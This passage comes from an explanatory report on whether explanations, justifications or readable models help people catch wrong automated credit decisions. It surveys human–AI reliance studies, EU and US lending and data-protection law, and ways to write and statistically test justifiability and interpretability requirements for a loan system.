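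Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In 24, the explanations didn't allow verification, and none of these showed that explanations produced complementary performance. In three of the 24, people and software together did outperform either alone, but they also did so without the explanations. In the other five, the explanations did allow verification, and all five showed complementary performance. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and could see the results when they did. For example, two studies used multiple-choice questions about long texts, with written reasons for the answers. Fok and Weld counted the one with interactive reasons, which succeeded, as allowing verification, but not the other, which failed. That may be correct, but a sceptic would want someone to sort the explanations before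 seeing the results.

The theory implies that no explanation can let the lender's officer verify that an applicant will default, because the default hasn't happened yet. But she can verify that a refusal is reasonable by the lender's own standard, because the payslip and the records of comparable borrowers already exist. The experiments described so far didn't score people on this but on whether they matched the true price, the true sentiment or what the stock did, so they provide little evidence about whether a justification helps people catch a decision that nobody can defend.

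### Fluent answers with and without sources

Language models usually justify their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these justifications affect people's judgment. They gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw a model's answer to every question, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation supporting the answer, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The explanations came from ChatGPT, and the researchers did not assume that they described how the model reached its answer, so this report counts them as justifications.

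The figures are the percentages of answers that people accepted:

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The wrong answers tended to sound more plausible because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which is what a lender would want from any form of reason. When an answer had both an explanation and sources, most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers disappeared.

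People rated explained answers as about equally well justified whether they were right or wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the ratings were 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. People were also much less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question when the response included an explanation. When the answer was right and had no sources, 71.4 percent said they were likely to ask one without an explanation, compared with 28.2 percent with an explanation.

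The best presentation depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, where the model was right half the time, people shown only sources were right 52.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 51.5 percent for those shown both sources and an explanation and 47.7 percent for those shown only an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 percent of the time, those shown both would be right about 74 percent of the time, and those shown only sources about 69 percent. But people shown both would still miss more of the model's errors than people shown only sources, and anyone who accepted every answer would be right 90 percent of the time. An organization that cares mainly about rare and serious mistakes should therefore not choose between presentations by average accuracy.

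Sources seem to fit the theory of verification, since a person can open one and check it, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for people who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the difference isn't necessarily due to what they read. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't guaranteed with a language model.

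Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. People accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, people still accepted most of those wrong answers.

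### What the pooled studies add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They express each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 70 percent of unassisted people. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

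Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. This is a weaker test than whether the person and AI together beat the better of the two working alone, because when the AI is better than the person, anything that makes the person accept more of its advice will raise their score. They report no matching link between explanations and passing the stronger test. They describe the analysis as exploratory, since studies with explanations differed from the others in many ways. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

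Their previous meta-analysis, from 2024, covered mostly older kinds of AI and also found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this loss was concentrated in decisions, whereas people and AI did better together at creating content, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. Explanations made no difference in the 2024 analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined its 370 results and found that participants had usually never learned the right answers. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 questions with no practice or feedback.

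When people had explanations but no feedback, people and software together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination scored 0.30 above, with a plausible range of −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when the software is reliable, and explanations then give them something to recognize the next time. The idea is plausible, but it rests on only 24 results with both explanations and feedback, and no study in the collection varied feedback to test its effect.

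In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned after every question whether they had been right. Those who saw explanations outperformed both people and software working alone, but so did those who saw only a confidence score. Good results in a study that combines explanations with feedback therefore do not by themselves show that the explanations helped.

If feedback does turn out to be necessary, lenders are badly placed to benefit. A loan officer can learn within minutes that she let a misreading of a payslip through, but she may wait years to find out whether approving a loan was a mistake, and she never finds out whether refusing one was.

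### An experiment that would settle it

The results suggest that a reason helps people catch wrong outputs when it points to something they can check quickly and they have the knowledge and inclination to check it. The results are much less informative about professionals, because so many participants were online workers, who benefited less from AI than other people in the studies Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. The studies also don't directly compare a justification with a readable model on the same decisions.

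A lender could run that comparison with its own officers. Each officer would review past applications along with the software's recommendation and confidence score. One group would see nothing else. A second would also see the loan formula with its weights, a third would see the applicant's feature attribution, and a fourth would see a justification with the payslip and the records of comparable borrowers attached. A fifth would see a paragraph of the same length with no relevant information, to measure how much of any effect comes from just having something to read. Half of each group would learn the right answer after every case.

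The researchers would plant several kinds of fault: a misread payslip, a comparison group that left out a favourable fact, and a penalty for the applicant's postcode. They would also include sound refusals and some loans that met the lender's standard but later defaulted. If Fok and Weld are right, the attached documents should help officers catch the misread payslips, and nothing should help them foresee the defaults. If Berger and colleagues are right, the groups with feedback should do better than the others in the later cases. Advocates of readable models would expect the second group to catch the postcode penalty, which the fourth group might miss if the justification didn't mention it.

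The experiment would need about 350 independent judgments of wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in their acceptance from 40 to 30 percent. In practice it would need more, because one officer's judgments resemble each other. Researchers should also record how long each review takes, since officers who catch errors only by spending ten minutes on every file may stop doing so when the queue grows.

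## What the law asks for

In the European Union, a person who is refused a loan can ask how the lender's software used her information, and new rules let her ask for a review of the decision. In the United States, the lender must give her its main reasons. None of these laws requires the model to be interpretable. Some come close to requiring a justification, but they mostly require an explanation of how the lender reached its decision.

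### Meaningful information about the logic

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions that software makes alone. Under Article 22, a lender can fully automate a refusal only if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if the law authorizes it, or if she has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or her consent must let her obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 also gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

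Lawyers argued for years about what that phrase covers. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation but creates no rights by itself. Górski recounts that some scholars saw a full right to explanation in the regulation and others only a limited right to be informed. Several national courts read the regulation narrowly. An appeal court in Amsterdam held that a company had to disclose only the overall weights of its factors, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. On that reading, a lender could tell the applicant only how heavily it weighs debt in general.

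Credit agencies raised another problem, because a lender could say that it hadn't calculated the score it bought, and the agency could say that it hadn't refused anyone. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the judgment did not settle how much information the applicant must then receive.

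The CJEU answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight, but the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she had not received enough information. Dun & Bradstreet still gave her nothing more, and the enforcing court asked the CJEU what information the company had to give her.

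An expert in the Austrian proceedings had proposed that the company disclose, among other things, the personal data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

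The CJEU set a different standard, under which the company must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the software used. The Court added that the Austrian judges could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result. If the score behind the refusal differed from the one she received, the company must also explain the difference.

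In the loan example, the lender could probably meet this standard by telling the applicant that it used her debts, her time in the job and her missed payments, and that it would have approved her if her debt payments had been under 32.5 percent of her income. Sending her only the formula would be risky, though a court might not consider three terms complex. If the formula included the postcode penalty, the lender would also have to tell her that it used her postcode. Citing only her short time in the job would probably break the law, even though that reason was true.

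The GDPR requires an explanation that is faithful to what the software did. If a lender used a neural network to assess a loan applicant, its record of past defaults would not answer her request for an explanation, because the record describes borrowers rather than the network. The CJEU held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. But the lender would not need a readable model, since it can rerun any model with different inputs to find a counterfactual, which is a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision.

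### When the company claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected its method. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to information about themselves if disclosure would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that national law cannot decide in advance that secrecy outweighs access. A company can't use secrecy as a reason to tell an applicant nothing. It has to hand the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see.

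This arrangement lets officials learn more about a model than applicants can. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, and Górski notes that the EU's AI Act lets market surveillance authorities see source code. An official could run the lender's model on pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, even if the applicant never sees more than a paragraph of explanation. Her protection then depends on whether the authority has the time and skill to examine the model.

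American judges accepted more secrecy in *Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending. According to Górski, they tolerated the lack of an explanation because separate reasons supported the decision. In effect, they accepted a justification for the decision instead of insight into the model. Under the European right, a company must explain its score even if there are good separate reasons for the decision. But the right applies only if the score largely determined the outcome, so it might not cover a decision that actually rested on separate reasons.

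### The right to a review

A lender could also try to avoid the GDPR's rules by having an officer make the final decision. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 makes this much less useful. Article 18(8), in the text published by the Council of the EU, applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The applicant can then ask the lender for human intervention, which consists of three rights:

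- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision
- a chance to give her own view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision

The lender must tell her promptly that it has rejected her and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. It must also tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the decision. If it rejected her because of a credit database search, she is entitled to know, free of charge, what the search found, which database the lender used and what categories of data it considered.

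The directive comes closer than the GDPR to requiring a justification, because it sets a standard outside the model. Under Article 18(3), the lender must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about the applicant's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan, and the lender must verify it. The lender may not use social networks as a source, or use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. In a review, an applicant from one of the penalized postcodes could argue that her neighbours' defaults are not part of her own circumstances. The lender would then have to defend the postcode term, and showing that it improves predictions would not be enough.

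Article 18 applies its strictest test to approvals. A lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, but it doesn't have to prove that a refusal was right. About 70 in 100 borrowers in the applicant's position repaid, so she arguably passes the test. The lender can still refuse her because its limit is 10 defaults in 100.

These rights are very new. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48* (2023), member states had to adopt the necessary laws by November 20, 2025 and apply them from November 20, 2026. A directive takes effect mainly through national law, so the applicant's position depends on where she lives:

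- Ireland's regulations took effect on time. The Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) explains that the new regime removes the old minimum of 200 euros, raises the maximum from 75,000 to 100,000 euros, and covers some interest-free credit.
- Finland also began applying its rules on November 20, as dawn.fi's *"Osta nyt, maksa myöhemmin" -maksutavoille uudet säännöt* (2026) reports. If a Finnish lender fails to assess a borrower properly, she owes no interest or fees, unless the breach was minor. This discourages careless lending but does nothing for someone the lender refused.
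- Spain missed the date without passing its reform, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). A Spanish applicant can still rely on the GDPR, which applies directly in every member state, but she generally can't enforce an unimplemented directive against a private lender.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, treats credit scoring as high-risk. Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system (the "provider") to make it transparent enough for whoever uses it (the "deployer") to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can interpret its output correctly and override it.

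These articles are the closest EU law comes to an interpretability requirement, but they require less than the term usually implies, because they concern a system's outputs rather than the relationships its model has learned. A loan officer can interpret a score of −0.5 correctly if the manual states what the score measures, where the cut-off is and how often the system is wrong, even if she never learns that the model penalizes certain postcodes. A readable formula would make compliance easier, but the Act doesn't require one.

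Article 86 entitles the person affected by a decision to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender might explain the system's role by telling her that the software calculated a score and an officer confirmed the refusal. The main elements of the decision could include the lender's limit on defaults and the evidence about her, which belong to a justification. Article 86 can therefore support a demand for an explanation of the system's role or for a justification, but it gives her no right to see inside the model.

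For most refused borrowers this will make no difference, because under Article 86(3) the right to an explanation does not apply where other EU law already provides it. Górski concludes that the credit directive displaces Article 86 for credit scoring. There may be exceptions, since Article 86 is displaced only "to the extent" that another law provides the right. Suppose a woman seeks an unsecured loan of 150,000 euros to buy a boat, and a loan officer genuinely decides, with the help of a credit score. The amount exceeds the directive's limit, and the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply. Article 86 could then be her only route to an explanation.

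The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them that summer. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The postponed duties include those in Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its starting date is less clear, but it will be hard to use before the rules on high-risk systems apply.

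### Explanation or justification

Lawyers still disagree about what a lender's explanation to the applicant must contain. Some hold that it only has to describe how the lender's software used her data, while others hold that it must also give a legal justification for refusing her.

The best argument for the technical reading is that it prevents companies from inventing respectable reasons afterwards. The company whose assessment had led to CK's refusal also told her that her credit score was very good. If it had only needed to defend the outcome, it could have offered a plausible reason, and the contradiction might have gone unnoticed. An account of what the software did can also reveal mistakes and forbidden factors that a well-written defence would hide. The technical reading also fits the text of the GDPR, because the right of access in Article 15 helps people check whether a company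 is handling their data lawfully. Górski cites a 2022 judgment in which the CJEU acknowledged that AI can make the reasons for a decision impossible to trace and so deprive people of their right to an effective remedy.

The best argument for requiring a justification is the purpose of the right. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU held that the main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision. A counterfactual explanation alone would give the applicant no argument against the refusal. European guidelines on the GDPR also support this reading. They tell companies to explain why they consider the categories of data pertinent and why a person's profile is relevant to the decision, and describing a computation doesn't explain either. Górski adds that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for decisions that involve automated processing.

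For the GDPR, the technical reading fits the judgment better, because the Court required the company to describe how it reached its assessment but not to defend it. The case for a justification is stronger under the credit directive. A reviewer can't sensibly reconsider a refusal without some standard for what makes a refusal good, and the applicant can't say much in a review without knowing that standard.

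A lender can satisfy both readings in one letter. To the original applicant, it might write:

> We have refused your application for a loan. Our software assessed whether you were likely to repay, and we relied on its score. The software used three facts about you: your debt payments take up 45 percent of your income, you have been in your job for one year, and you have missed no payments in the past year. We would have approved the loan if your debt payments had been below 32.5 percent of your income, or if you had been in your job for more than two years and eight months. We do not lend where more than 10 in 100 comparable borrowers failed to repay. Among past borrowers with similar debts and time in the job, 30 in 100 failed to repay. You can ask a member of our staff to explain the assessment, and you can give us your own view and have us review both the assessment and the decision. The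 service named below offers debt advice.

The part about the three facts is an explanation, and the default rates are a justification. A lender that followed the technical reading could leave out the default rates. The applicant could still correct a mistake about her debts, but she could not object to the comparison group.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American law is much older and requires much less text. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses her, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or say her score was too low.

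The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A notice to the applicant could therefore give her reasons in two short lines:

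> Excessive obligations in relation to income
>
> Length of employment

Both phrases come from the regulation's sample form. They amount to a very short explanation, which has to be accurate but doesn't have to justify the reasons it gives. If the lender had penalized her for her postcode and this was a principal reason, it would have to list the postcode. She could then challenge its use under the Act's ban on discrimination.

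Regulation B also does not prescribe a method for identifying the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or those on which she fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce results substantially similar to those of either method.

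Suppose that people who barely pass have, on average, a debt share of 0.30, two years in the job and 0.2 missed payments, which gives a score of 0.1. The applicant's gaps, in points, are then:

| She is compared with | Debt share | Years in job | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who barely passed | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| All applicants | −0.6 | −1.2 | +0.6 |

Her main problem is debt when she is compared with people who barely passed, but her short time in the job when she is compared with all applicants. The difference hardly matters in a model with three features, since both methods put the same two factors on the notice. If a model had fifty features and the notice listed four, the choice of method could determine whether she learned about a particular factor. The comparison with people who barely passed seems more useful to her, because their applications are the closest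 to hers that succeeded. A lender that measured every factor against zero would count her year in the job in her favour and leave it off the notice. That probably would not comply, since both official methods count it against her.

These methods assume that each factor has its own score, which is true of a weighted sum but not of a neural network. In a May 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that a lender may not use such an algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau also cautioned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that relies on them must be able to check their accuracy. In a second circular, in September 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest phrase from the sample form when that phrase doesn't state the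 real reason.

The bureau has since retreated from guidance, withdrawing 67 guidance documents in May 2025. A lender should check that both circulars are still in effect before relying on them. But the circulars only interpreted the law, so withdrawing them would not permit a lender to use a model whose decisions it can't explain. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act itself, and the commentary on Regulation B still requires those reasons to be accurate.

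This duty gives lenders a practical reason to prefer a readable model, though no rule requires one. A lender can calculate the reasons exactly from the formula and show a regulator how it did so. If it uses a neural network, it has to show that its feature attributions are accurate, and it may decide that a slightly better AUC isn't worth the extra work.

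## Writing and testing the two requirements

The law doesn't specify how readable a model must be or how good a justification must be, so a lender that wants either quality has to write its own requirement. It also needs an acceptance criterion, which is a measurable condition the software must meet to satisfy the requirement. Engineers have long experience writing such criteria for speed and accuracy, but very little for justifiability or interpretability.

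### What practitioners report

Habibullah and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning and then ran an online survey. Forty-two people answered at least part of the survey, and the researchers analysed answers from up to 30 of them, depending on the question. Only one interviewee brought up justifiability, in the last interview, and only one brought up interpretability, whereas eight brought up accuracy or correctness.

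The survey asked people to rate the importance of 25 qualities from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for the two qualities, grouped by where the respondents worked:

| | Academia | Industry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifiability | 3.17 | 3.89 | 4.13 |
| Interpretability | 3.25 | 3.78 | 4.00 |

Respondents from industry rated both qualities higher than academics did, but the groups were very small. The industry averages are consistent with nine ratings of each quality, totaling 35 points for justifiability and 34 for interpretability, so the two would have tied if one person had rated justifiability a point lower. The gap of 0.72 between industry and academia is larger, but if individual ratings typically lie about a point from their group's average, chance alone would produce a gap that size about one time in ten. The paper ranks justifiability fourth among industry's priorities,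 although the averages it reports put justifiability joint eleventh.

The study gives stronger evidence that practitioners find such qualities hard to measure. All ten interviewees said they measured them or needed to, but many struggled to explain how they recorded the results. Explainability and fairness are difficult to quantify, unlike accuracy, which has standard measures. In the survey, 19 of 25 people agreed that missing baselines make measurement hard, and 25 of 27 agreed that measurement depends on context. A software architect commented that "most important in industry are acceptance criteria".

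### From a quality to a requirement

Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2024), in *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems*, propose a way to get from a general quality to a specific requirement. Habibullah (2025), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems*, makes it part of his doctoral thesis. The framework has five steps, which developers can revisit in any order:

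1. Choose the qualities that matter for the system and rank them.
2. Define each quality for this system and decide which parts of the system it covers.
3. Find conflicts between qualities and settle them. One example is that some networks recognize images accurately but give little insight into their predictions.
4. List the measurements that will show whether the system has each quality.
5. Fill in a template for each specific requirement, including a reason for it, a measurement, a target and a responsible person.

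The worked example is a requirement that a self-driving system detect lane divisions with an F-score of 99.99999 percent. An F-score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real lane divisions that the model finds. The target is precise, but hardly anyone could test it. Even to show that an ordinary error rate is below one in ten million, a developer would need about 30 million independent tests without a mistake. Whoever sets a threshold should work out at the same time how many tests it would take to check it.

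All five practitioners who gave feedback on the framework saw a need for something like it. Three thought that filling in the template for every requirement would take too long, and three wanted it to take more account of people's roles. The second complaint matters here because none of the template's twelve fields is for the audience. The lender should add one, since an applicant may not understand a model that an analyst can read.

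### Which part of the system each requirement covers

The second step is to identify which parts of a system a quality covers. In their 2022 paper, Habibullah and colleagues assigned each of 19 qualities to one or more of five parts: the training data, the learning algorithm, the model, its results and the whole system. They left out justifiability and interpretability. Their search for interpretability returned more than 1,200 results, the cut-off for closer study, and they found no relevant papers on justifiability.

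Their reasoning about other qualities can fill the gap. For example, they assign repeatability to the results and the whole system because the results vary, not the model.

By the same reasoning, justifiability applies mainly to the results, because someone has to show that a result is right or reasonable. It also applies to the whole system, because a justification needs the lender's standard, its records of past borrowers and the officer who reviews a refusal, all of which are outside the model. The lender may also have to defend its choice of data or model, but that is an argument for using the system at all and belongs in an assurance case.

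Interpretability is a property of both the model and the training data, because the definition covers relationships in the data as well as those the model has learned. The two can differ. If doctors flatten the asthma curve in the pneumonia model, the model no longer predicts lower risk for patients with asthma, but the pattern is still in the records. A requirement should therefore specify whether people must be able to read the model, the data or both. Interpretability can't be judged from a single result, because a score of −0.5 doesn't show how missed payments affect the model's scores. The learning algorithm matters only indirectly. An algorithm that produces short lists of rules makes a readable model more likely, but people can't learn about borrowers from the algorithm itself.

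Practitioners don't usually split their requirements between the system and the model. In the survey, 21 of 29 respondents defined their requirements over the whole system, while eight of the ten interviewees defined them over the model. A lender that defined both requirements over the system, or both over the model, would probably test one of them in the wrong place.

### Wording for the loan system

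The lender could write its two requirements as follows. The thresholds are invented.

| | Justifiability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | For every refusal, the lender can show that it was reasonable on the evidence available that day. | A credit analyst who did not build the model can describe how each input affects the score. |
| Part of the system | Refusals and the process for reviewing them | The model in use and the records behind it |
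| Audience | Refused applicants and the officers who review refusals | Credit analysts, internal auditors and regulators |
| Standard | The lender refuses loans only where more than 10 in 100 comparable borrowers defaulted. It fixes comparison groups in advance and bases them on applicants' own finances. | The description matches what the model computes, including any effects of inputs in combination. |
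| Evidence | The applicant's payslip and loan statements, and the default record of her comparison group | The formula or curves, and a written account of each relationship |
| Threshold | Reviewers find at least 95% of sampled refusals reasonable and reject at least 90% of planted wrong ones. | Analysts find at least 90% of planted relationships and predict at least 90% of decisions. The written account matches at least 99% of approvals and 99% of refusals. Experts review every relationship. |
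| Person responsible | Head of lending | Head of model risk |

For the percentages, the lender should require the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval to reach the threshold. Otherwise a system could pass because of a lucky sample.

The 95 percent threshold determines whether the lender may keep using the system. If the lender refuses 2,000 people a year, it could meet the threshold with 100 unjustified refusals, but it would still have to reverse any refusal that fails a review.

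Whether a system meets the two requirements also depends on parts other than the model. If the program that reads payslips gets an applicant's income wrong, the error can put her in the wrong comparison group, and the refusal may then be unjustified even if the loan model works perfectly. In the survey, 22 of 26 people agreed that measuring one quality can depend on another.

### Testing the justifications

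Suppose that the lender draws 400 refusals at random and gives each file, with its justification, to reviewers who had no part in the decision. They find 380 of the refusals reasonable. (All the results in this test are invented.) That is exactly 95 percent, but the sample could be slightly better or worse than the lender's refusals in general. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range:

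[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share that reviewers accepted, n is the number of refusals, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.95 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 92.4 to 96.7 percent. So the lender hasn't shown that at least 95 percent of its refusals are reasonable, but it hasn't shown that fewer than 95 percent are, either.

To pass with a sample of 400 refusals, the lender would need reviewers to accept at least 389. If reviewers would accept 97 percent of all its refusals, the lender would need a sample of about 800 to have an 80 percent chance of passing. If they would accept exactly 95 percent, a larger sample wouldn't help, and the lender would have to improve its decisions or the justifications for them.

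The reviewers might also be too easy to persuade. To check, the lender mixes in 100 wrong refusals without telling the reviewers which ones they are. It takes applications that meet its standard, plants a fault in each that leads to a refusal, and produces the justifications in the usual way. The reviewers reject only 60 of these refusals, with an interval of about 50 to 69 percent. They needed to reject 96 to meet the 90 percent threshold. The lender fails this part of the test because its justifications persuade reviewers too easily.

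This result also casts doubt on the 380. Suppose the reviewers accept every reasonable refusal and 40 percent of the unreasonable ones. If r is the true share of reasonable refusals, they will accept

r + 0.4(1 − r)

of the total. This equals 0.95 when r is about 0.917, so about 33 of the 400 refusals would be unreasonable, rather than 20. But if the reviewers also mistakenly reject 2 percent of the reasonable ones, r is about 0.948. The lender should therefore include some refusals that it knows are sound, to measure both kinds of mistake. Even then the correction is rough, because planted faults may be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

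The number of faults caught of each type is more useful for fixing the problem than the total. The reviewers might have caught 36 of 40 misread payslips, 15 of 30 postcode penalties, but only 9 of 30 comparison groups that left out a favourable fact. The lender would then know that attaching the payslip works well, and that reviewers need to see the other comparison groups the applicant could have belonged to.

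### When reviewers disagree

Suppose that a second team reviews the same 400 refusals independently and also accepts 380. The teams agree about 370 of them, or 92.5 percent. This sounds like strong agreement, but two teams that each accepted 95 percent of refusals at random would agree 90.5 percent of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

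Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.925 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.21. On the scale that Habibullah and colleagues use for a related measure, Fleiss' kappa, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as fair and values above 0.60 as substantial.

The low kappa reflects real disagreement, since each team rejected 20 refusals but they had only 5 in common. If a refusal counts as reasonable only when both teams accept it, the lender's score is 365 out of 400, or about 91 percent. If one team's approval is enough, the score is 395, or about 99 percent. The requirement has to specify which rule applies.

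Reviewers may disagree because they are careless or because the standard is vague, for example about which borrowers are comparable. Discussing the disagreements and then reviewing a new sample can help. When Habibullah and colleagues did this while sorting research papers, their kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.72 for papers on maintainability but fell from 0.50 to 0.44 for usability. The lender should report the counts alongside kappa, because kappa alone can be misleading. The three researchers report a kappa of 1.00 for justifiability, but they judged only three papers and rejected all of them. Kappa is undefined when everyone gives the same answer every time, because the formula divides zero by zero.

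### Testing whether people can read the model

An interpretability test needs readers who didn't build the model, because its builders already know what they put into it. The lender can test these readers in four ways.

**Planted relationships.** The lender makes many versions of the model, each with one added relationship, such as a penalty for certain postcodes or for applying late at night. Analysts who don't know what to look for then describe what each version has learned. They could miss four out of 100 versions and still meet the 90 percent threshold, but with only 35 versions they would need a perfect score. The lender should also include some unaltered versions, because an analyst who reports a suspicious pattern every time will find all the planted ones. The test should be easy for a model with three weights, so it is more informative for a model with hundreds of terms or a neural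 network.

**Fidelity on unseen cases.** If analysts read a simplified description instead of the model, the lender has to check that the two give the same decisions on applications that nobody used to write the description. The original loan formula is its own description, so the two always agree. With a network, overall agreement can be high even if the description is often wrong about one kind of decision. Suppose a network approves 9,000 of 10,000 unseen applications, and its description disagrees with 50 of the approvals and 250 of the 1,000 refusals. Overall agreement is 97 percent, but the description is wrong about a quarter of the refusals.

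A description with high fidelity can also be wrong about which inputs a model uses. If people in certain postcodes usually have high debts, a description that mentions only debt may match most decisions of a network that actually uses postcodes. Testing the network on pairs of applications that differ only in postcode would reveal this.

**Predicting outputs.** Analysts receive the description and some new applications, and predict what the model will do. Under the invented formula, someone who spends 20 percent of her income on debt, has six years in her job and has missed two payments scores 1.0 − 0.8 + 1.8 − 3.0 = −1.0, so the lender refuses her. With one missed payment she would score 0.5 and get the loan. An analyst who understands the model should predict both results. The lender should use equal numbers of approvals and refusals, since otherwise an analyst could do well by always predicting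 approval. It should also give the same applications to analysts without the description, to measure how much the description helps. Analysts who do well on this test may still miss bad outputs, because in the apartment experiments people who could predict a simple model still followed its mistakes.

**Expert review of directions.** Before seeing the model, credit experts write down whether they expect each input to raise or lower the score. They then compare their expectations with what the model learned. In the loan formula, debt and missed payments lower the score and years in the job raise it, as most experts would expect. The asthma rule would have failed this comparison. The experts write their expectations down first because people can usually think of a reason for a pattern once they have seen it.

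For this requirement, the lender should count only whether experts could review every relationship, because a model can be readable even if a relationship runs in an unexpected direction. If the experts find something alarming, the lender should decide separately whether to repair or reject the model.

### What technical standards add

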